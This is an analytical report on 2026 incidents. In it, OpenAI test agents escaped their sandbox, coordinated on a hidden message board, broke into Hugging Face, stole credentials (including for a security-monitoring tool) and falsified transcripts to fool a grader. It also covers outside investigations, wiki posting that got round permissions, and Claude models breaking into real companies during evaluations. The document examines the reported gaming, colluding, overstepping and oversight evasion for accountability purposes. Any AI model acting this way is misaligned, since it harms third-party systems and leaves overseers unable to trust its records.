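OpenAI's admission of 21 July deserves less credit than it first seems to, because Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server and had gone to the authorities. The connection would probably have become public anyway. The August report is better evidence of candour. It disclosed that a team had seen the message board in May and that the on-call staff had let the test continue in June, both damaging facts that no outsider could have found.

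OpenAI also conceded that it might have caught the agents with AI monitors, which it already used to read the chains of thought of most of its internal coding agents but had not run on these tests. It then found in its training records that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made it more likely to cheat again. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents "rose sharply".

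The test made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

The timeline at the end of OpenAI's report shows that on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud storage. These included credentials for the tool that OpenAI used to monitor its own security. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, and so with the evidence about the incident. OpenAI does not discuss that possibility. It does say that agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see.

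OpenAI's reassurances in the same report warrant more caution. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors by studying this incident, so their success on it is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. That may well be right, but OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary and does not publish enough detail for others to repeat them.

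### What CrowdStrike and Hugging Face could confirm

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, early in its response. On 29 July, OpenAI said CrowdStrike was one of the advisers helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected other companies. The August report describes this work as validating "key findings". OpenAI does not list those findings or say whether CrowdStrike had reservations about any of them, and the report includes no statement from CrowdStrike.

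OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts it retained to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because legal privilege may then protect the results from disclosure. OpenAI had reason to be careful, since Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, had asked why the government was not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The SEC's 2005 settlement with the New York Stock Exchange ruled out using privilege to withhold results, but no public agency had set such terms for CrowdStrike's work. CrowdStrike's involvement makes a gross error about the intrusion less likely, but an outsider can't say by how much.

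Hugging Face's evidence is stronger because Hugging Face published it, in a detailed post-mortem released in late July, about a month before OpenAI's report. Schneier quotes the post-mortem's summary at length. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the attacker took between 9 and 13 July. Many were recorded in logs that the agents had left on an outside computer they were using as a base, and the investigators matched these logs with Hugging Face's own. They concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

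Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An outside investigator who relies on a developer's models could be blocked in the same way.

The two companies' accounts agree on the main events at Hugging Face, and the matching credentials link their evidence. But Hugging Face could not see into OpenAI's network. It cited OpenAI's blog for how the agents had escaped, and OpenAI says it contributed to the post-mortem. Hugging Face's logs therefore support OpenAI's account of the attack but provide almost no check on its account of the previous two months.

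The logs also could not show why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI had said much the same on 21 July. In its August summary, OpenAI gave a different explanation based on the agents' chains of thought. Most of the agents already had the answers, but had read that the test's grader would also check how they had found them. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

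The outside investigators, whom OpenAI had allowed to study the agents' behaviour, also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the grader. But OpenAI's technical report presents the attack chiefly as an attempt to steal solutions. OpenAI published both explanations on the same day, so it probably didn't hide the better one on purpose. Still, anyone who read only the technical report, which is the longer and more official document, would get the weaker explanation.

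### What the report leaves out

The most important gap in the technical evidence is the missing prompts that OpenAI gave its agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or rewrite. OpenAI did not answer her question about this. In July it had described the test as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". More of the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt if it told the agents to succeed by any available means than if it set clear limits that they ignored.

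OpenAI's summary gives one clue about what the prompt said. It quotes an agent that reasoned, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF" (HF is Hugging Face). This suggests that the prompt limited the task and that at least one agent recognised the limit. But the quote is the agent's paraphrase of its instructions, and OpenAI could easily have published the original wording.

Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. She criticised OpenAI for leaving out the striking messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat. The summary partly makes up for this by including around two dozen short excerpts from messages and chains of thought. In one unflattering excerpt, an agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some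 tried to stop the transfer of private data. Benston's complaint about the Nasdaq tapes also applies here, because OpenAI chose the excerpts and readers cannot tell how common either reaction was.

Some of the companies the agents reached are hard to identify. On 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. The August report describes an account at an unnamed "Organization 1" and an application on Modal, a cloud computing service. It does not explain what happened to the two accounts the agents only read.

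The report says little about the people involved, which is its biggest weakness as an account of OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the message board in May or say whom that team told. It does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue, or who decided to restart testing on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such cases. METR (2026) notes that the outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's investigation process either, so neither report published on 26 August explains these decisions.

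OpenAI submitted its investigation to two bodies of its own, a group of its safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee as independent oversight. It resembles the committee of governors that reviewed FINRA after Madoff, except that FINRA's committee published its own findings, including a fairly detailed account of who had misread which warning.

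### The German wiki

Nine days after OpenAI published its report, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, the German programming site. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, and some discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators.

A small group of researchers, not OpenAI, brought this incident to light, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The group, which included Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, came across the posts in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. About half the agents had names that pointed to OpenAI, and server logs led to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

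It is less certain when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If that means at least two weeks, they knew before the technical report appeared. Some employees may have known much earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the posts and shut the agents down. However, Reuters describes repeated visits after the episode, which would fit a later discovery.

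OpenAI could settle the question by giving a date, but it did not do so when it acknowledged the incident on 5 September. Satter reports that it did not immediately answer his questions about what it had known or why it had waited. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, which European law may have required, but would not say when.

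OpenAI's defence was that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. The two incidents did indeed involve different agents. Fortune (2026) explains that those in the wiki incident had permission to use the web, while those that attacked Hugging Face had to escape first. But OpenAI's report also covered an episode in May that it considered unrelated, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network, which it included "to provide a more complete account of relevant activity". It also described OpenAI's search through training records for agents that had improvised ways to communicate. To illustrate the findings, OpenAI printed a made-up message and called it "highly representative of the behavior we saw". Readers would have learned more from a real message and the name of the site where an agent had posted it.

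Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI replied that claims its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Because the sources are anonymous and OpenAI denies the claim outright, outsiders can't tell which account is true. An investigator with access to OpenAI's emails could find out fairly quickly, as Kotz did when he looked into personal conflicts at the SEC.

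### More websites and a wider review

After the researchers published their findings, others searched for similar traces, and within five days six sets of investigators had found more. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that one researcher counted 18 further websites and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Many investigators matched unusual strings of text on the wiki with identical strings elsewhere. The sites included a school chemistry wiki from 2008 and link-shortening services at two universities.

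The agents seem to have had permission to read the web but not to post on it. They got around this by using old sites that accepted edits through unusual commands. Reuters acknowledges that most of what they left was closer to spam than to hacking, though the operator of DSEwiki spent hours cleaning it up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. In July, OpenAI promised to notify the owners of services where its agents had used other people's credentials. It did not tell Reuters whether it was contacting the owners of these sites.

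The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists an incident, dated 18 June, involving an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. The agent reportedly got past repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. This happened more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not mention it in the August report or the summary.

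OpenAI told Reuters on 9 September that it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack in "severity or scale". It had said almost the same thing on 28 July. The statement was probably true both times, but it would also have been true if OpenAI had known about the wiki, the Australian service and dozens of other sites. Because OpenAI was comparing other incidents with its worst known one, the statement rules out only another incident that serious or large. A list of the review's findings, with dates, would have been more useful, even if OpenAI had to mark it as incomplete.

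### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced most of its changes with the August report. It now requires monitors to read the chains of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff on call day and night. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June the on-call staff could let the test run unless they saw a reason to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, which is an improvement if staff follow it even when a pause is disruptive.

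OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which warnings staff must pass on, who must respond, and who can approve a restart. It has cut its research systems' access to the internet and separated them more strictly from one another. It paused some training in August to make such changes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the report. OpenAI spent time and money on these steps, so they are better evidence that it took the attack seriously than anything it wrote about lessons learned.

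The changes do much less for outsiders who want to check OpenAI's next account. After the wiki story, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act against the company's intentions. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the law should require disclosure. Under a voluntary framework, OpenAI would still decide which cases qualified.

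The evidence may also get worse. OpenAI could explain the agents' motives only because the agents had reasoned openly in their chains of thought, and its new monitors also depend on chains of thought. According to Nolan, OpenAI's own tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought reveals about possible misbehaviour.

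## The METR and Redwood investigation inside OpenAI

Three people from outside OpenAI read the agents' chains of thought themselves: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

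METR and Redwood could test whether OpenAI had shown them all the relevant transcripts, which readers of a company's report can almost never do. When they first checked, most were missing, and OpenAI then gave them more. But OpenAI decided what they could investigate, supplied nearly all their evidence and could cut what they wrote.

### What OpenAI let them investigate

Wijk and colleagues took no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to help them read the transcripts. This doesn't look like much of a conflict of interest, since they used it all for the investigation. However, it made them dependent on OpenAI for their main tool. OpenAI limited how much text they could process per minute, and raised that limit tenfold over the three visits when they asked.

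OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software-package program on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The team had no mandate to check whether a model had gained this access earlier. Almost all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. At its request, OpenAI supplied one from 26 June, in which the agent found a message board that other agents were already using. Agents were therefore cooperating by the first day of the period.

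The two sides agreed that the team would establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to their behaviour.

The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal for root-cause investigations by outsiders, which it had published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The proposal included three further questions that the agreement left out:

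- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how the developer could correct it

Without these questions, the team could describe what the agents had done but say little about why they were inclined to do it or whether they would do it again. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes.

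OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym, which was reasonable and produced a useful answer. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. But this question directed attention to a test that others had designed, while the excluded question about training concerned OpenAI's own work. OpenAI discussed its training in its own report, but the outside team did not check that part.

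The limits also affected what readers learned about other incidents. Several OpenAI researchers told the team that, since at least May, the models involved had tended to create various kinds of unauthorised message boards. Their account was directly relevant to whether there was a broader pattern, but that question was out of scope, so the account appeared only in a footnote. The German wiki came to light nine days later.

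The team could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another break-in, but it prevented the team from testing explanations in the most direct way, by giving the model the same task with one thing changed and seeing whether it behaved differently.

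The team filled one gap in OpenAI's report, which left out the agents' prompts. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to attack its target using only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the task. They describe the instructions without quoting them, but their account makes it harder to argue that the agents were simply following instructions.

### How the evidence grew

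OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team learned so much from the two later visits that it substantially rewrote its report after each one.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because it did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The main kinds of activity, but not how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was |
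| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Which agents led the large joint projects, how those projects developed, and that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

The team also received a copy of the message board, but the full version arrived only late on the last day of the July visit. Its 1.2 million entries amounted to somewhat over 70,000 separate messages and files, because agents split long files across hundreds or thousands of entries.

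On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. The team offered to go ahead without the data if it could describe the resulting limitations, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take substantial extra time.

During the August visits, the team tested how complete its 285 transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which meant the team's evidence lacked most of the activity it had come to investigate.

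OpenAI deserves credit for running a larger version of a test that showed its own records to be inadequate, and for then inviting the team back. It had originally selected transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in, which was not necessarily an attempt to hide anything. This is a natural way to find the most relevant transcripts, but it tends to miss agents doing something nobody had thought to look for. For the last visit, OpenAI searched all the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the message board and found 1,196, some of which the team already had. An outsider can understand and evaluate a simple rule like this much more easily than a company's judgement about what is relevant.

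The extra transcripts changed the team's understanding of the incident. The team had seen the word "PHASEONE" throughout the message board and taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It turned out to be a name, usually that of a single agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The team also learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified some of their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of events and of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during those two days (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

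Even the final transcripts did not record when each action happened. OpenAI said it did not have time to reconstruct the timestamps, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. As a check, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. Some other estimates may be off by hours, which matters when the team needs the order of events to tell which agent started something.

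### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The team searched all the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

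To work out the agents' motives, the team had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the test's automatic grader, about 60 as joining mainly for that reason, and roughly 30 as joining mainly to find answers or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they often found the two motives hard to separate. The excerpts they read themselves support the same conclusion, but the percentages are rough.

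### What a sample of 100 can prove

On the last visit, the team repeated its completeness check, which tests whether the records handed over include everything relevant. It again drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI model search the larger set of transcripts for the origin of each one.

The model traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that wrote each one. According to the appendix of the report by Wijk and colleagues, it linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, usually because part of that agent's transcript was missing. It could not place the remaining message. The appendix's table lists seven messages in the second group, not six, so its rows add up to 101. This is probably an error, and it makes little difference to the result.

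The team concluded that agents in its set had written "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim. Suppose that agents outside the set wrote a share *p* of all the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains no more than one of theirs is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹.

If *p* is 5%, this probability is about 4%, so a gap that large is unlikely. If *p* is 3%, it is about 19%, so the team could easily have got the same result with nearly 2,000 of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages unaccounted for. The best single estimate is still that about 1% of these messages came from agents outside the set.

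A sample of this size is much worse at detecting a small, deliberate omission. If OpenAI had withheld a few transcripts whose agents wrote one in every thousand messages, there is about a 90% chance that the sample would have contained none of those messages. The method also tests agents in proportion to how much they wrote, so it provides the least evidence about an agent that read the board and acted on it but seldom posted.

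Both the transcripts and the message board records came from OpenAI. The check compares the two, so it would reveal a missing transcript only if the agent's messages were still on the board. To hide an agent completely, OpenAI would have had to remove both its transcript and its messages. The check can't rule this out, but nothing suggests that it happened, and it would have been difficult to do without leaving replies to deleted messages.

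The agents might also have altered the board. By 19 July, they had gained administrator access to the system that ran it, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The team saw agents try to delete messages but found no case in which they succeeded. It had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not tell whether they succeeded that day.

The team also relied on OpenAI to help determine where the agents had communicated. The copied section of the program contained about 20 million entries, and the team worked directly only with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. It examined the rest with the help of an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of deliberate messages. Agents had also communicated in other parts of the program. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of that traffic. This was consistent with what the team had seen, but the team did not check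 the figure carefully.

Hugging Face's evidence offers a way around this dependence. The transcripts show agents losing access on 13 July, the date Hugging Face says it shut them out. A stronger test would be to trace a random sample of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered to the transcripts. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs, so it could not have made both sets of records incomplete in the same way. This test would cover only the attack itself.

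### Falsified transcripts and an AI reviewer

Even a complete transcript can contain false entries. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the team read (at least 96), recording commands or results that did not match what had happened. Every case the team found was small and obvious, and appeared to be an experiment. Where the agents explained themselves, they wanted to deceive the test's grader, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They didn't appear to be trying to deceive human investigators.

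Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, though they admit that a good enough forgery might be undetectable. They argue that the agents would probably have left intermediate attempts behind if they had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgeries. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker because their search overlooked several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

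OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed had changed its monitors' logs. It may have been referring to attempts to edit stored entries, and the outside team also found none that succeeded. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably not realise that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of the team's reading, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI had to turn off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which had interfered with the work. The model then produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

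GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis could be misleading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, labelled to look like a routine diagnostic test. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first review might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

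The team noticed no case in which the model lied about what it had read, but says it might have missed one. It adds that reading so many transcripts of cooperating agents could have encouraged the model to side with them. The method therefore depends on the model being honest, and would be least reliable after an incident in which models worked together to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they could have used another company's model. That would have reduced the risk, but OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

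The investigators defend the use of AI on practical grounds. They say careful people with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but three people could not have read this material in six days. Even with AI, they ran out of time. They did 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full set of transcripts, and had little chance to read the results of three, including the search on how agents evaded security checks.

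### Redactions and judgement calls

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general terms of its work, but kept the right to redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, although the private version contained more than 100. It also removed details of how it trained and used the unreleased model, how many agents it launched and how much computing it allowed them. The team paraphrased some of the missing quotations and usually marked omissions.

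METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts mentioned in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the team mention it, the team could not honestly have printed that sentence. Readers would then have known from its absence that something was missing, even if they could not learn what it was. This safeguard is clever and easy to adopt, because any developer that invites outside investigators could accept it without revealing a secret.

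The statement applies only to missing information. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes probably improved the report, but readers have no earlier version to compare it with.

The New York Stock Exchange's 2005 settlement let the SEC compare the outside auditor's fuller account with the published conclusions. Wijk and colleagues gave their fuller account to OpenAI, and the terms they describe did not provide for anyone else to receive it.

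The team also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions but does not list the judgement calls, so readers can't tell whether they concerned minor wording or the decision to leave something out. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone to have this influence, because it could decide whether to invite outsiders again.

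### Critics and the authors' defence

The day after publication, Jackson and Ford argued in the AI newsletter Transformer that the limits of the investigation were as worrying as its findings. They praised the three researchers, gave OpenAI credit for inviting them, and accepted that there might be good reasons for a narrow scope, given how much there was to examine in so little time. But they objected that a company with a lot at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Greenblatt himself had half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output).

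Wijk and colleagues present the investigation as an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still going on and its staff were unusually busy. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth, and the company gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. They think involving outsiders this early is very valuable. They also want to avoid punishing companies for sharing bad news, since a company that expects only criticism has little reason to let outsiders investigate.

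These positions overlap. Cotra wrote that society should not have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in investigators or share data, and Jackson and Ford quote that view to support their own argument. The authors judged the investigation as a voluntary first attempt, while the critics saw it as the only independent check on a very serious incident.

The critics' objection is strongest on OpenAI's own conduct. The investigation gives outsiders good reason to believe that roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and fairly good reason to believe the explanation of why they did. But it provides almost no evidence about the decisions OpenAI's staff made before the attack. Those decisions were out of scope, so more time and better software would not have helped.

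### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About five weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

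The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals of the three safety researchers on 1 October. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information in violation of its policies. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's leadership and safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied publicly the next morning. OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

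The three researchers gave separate accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

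They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not say what they were. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employer often has good reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, and a company that shares secrets with outsiders needs staff who follow its rules on handling them. The accounts of Korbak's dismissal are also partly compatible, since he could have broken a rule about information while doing the job OpenAI had given him. An outsider can't judge that without knowing what OpenAI allowed him to tell METR and what he actually told it.

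The dismissals could weaken future investigations even if OpenAI was justified. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they depended on employees to explain how the company had assembled its data and to find more on request. Employees who help the next team will know that METR's contact lost his job, and that he says it was because of how he talked to METR. Some may answer only the exact questions they are asked. The three dismissed researchers also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

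Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that at the end of the month 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight exists.

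## Anthropic's search of its old test records and METR's review of its risk report

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. That same day it found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet during security tests, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered real companies' systems.

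This search tested how much Anthropic knew about its models' past behavior. In October, METR tested whether Anthropic knew enough about its models to call the risk of a catastrophe low, which is harder to establish.

### The July search

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did.

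The three cases covered six runs, because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs. Anthropic considered those four the most damaging, since Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

Freedman and Hadfield blame a contractor for the open connection. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with the contractor and accepts that either firm could have caught it by checking the connection beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its recent security work had overlooked evaluations. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The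 evidence of the April break-in therefore went unnoticed in its records for about three months.

On Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to notify the three companies. It reached two, which had not noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third. Outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the incidents, unlike in the Hugging Face case.

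No one without a stake in the matter had checked that account when it appeared. Irregular helped with the review and knew the exercises well, but it shared the blame for the open connection. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review.

### The incident that the search missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. In July it had relied on AI agents to search the records, and they had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's review, so the review improved Anthropic's own investigation before the review had started.

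The September post also made the worst of the July cases look more serious. In July, Anthropic had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

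That wording allows for lesser incidents, much as OpenAI's phrase "severity or scale" did. Anthropic had already reported some in its August post, where it said that models had exploited various flaws in the isolation of its internal tests, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that there wasn't a fifth. A search that misses a quarter of serious incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than an unfamiliar one.

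METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

### More candid, less observant

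Anthropic's July disclosure is good evidence of candour, because the company could probably have kept quiet for a long time, perhaps permanently. Its description of the review as "proactive" is too favourable, since by its own account it started the review because of OpenAI's admission. But that admission didn't oblige Anthropic to publish what it found.

The same disclosure shows a weakness in Anthropic's detection of incidents. Claude broke into a company in January. Anthropic had the transcripts throughout but did not learn of the break-in until August, after one search had already missed it.

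These two effects can cancel out when outsiders interpret Anthropic's silence. Suppose they used to think that Anthropic would detect 80% of serious incidents and disclose 60% of those, so they expected to hear about 48% of serious incidents. If the disclosure persuades them that Anthropic detects only 50% but discloses 90% of those, they should now expect to hear about 45%. A year without disclosures would then reassure them slightly less than before, even though they think the company is much more honest.

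However, a developer that overlooks incidents can start fixing the problem itself by improving its monitoring. One that hides them needs someone who can force it to disclose them. Anthropic has since built monitors that block the action, end the task and alert a person when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online. It says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but, like OpenAI's, they were built with the benefit of hindsight.

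Meta soon disclosed an incident too, which meant that three large developers had made such disclosures in under three weeks. On 8 August, Freedman and Hadfield grouped Meta's incident with the other two and argued that the public knew of these failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Their argument fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. At Anthropic, at least, the timing of the disclosure reflects when the company looked, because the break-ins were months old, so a developer that has disclosed nothing may not have searched.

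### Taking the model's word for it

In July Anthropic also gave a partly wrong explanation for the break-ins. It wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or habits its developer did not intend. It said Claude had been following instructions to attack what it took for a simulation. The main evidence was Claude's chain of thought, in which it often called the real internet simulated.

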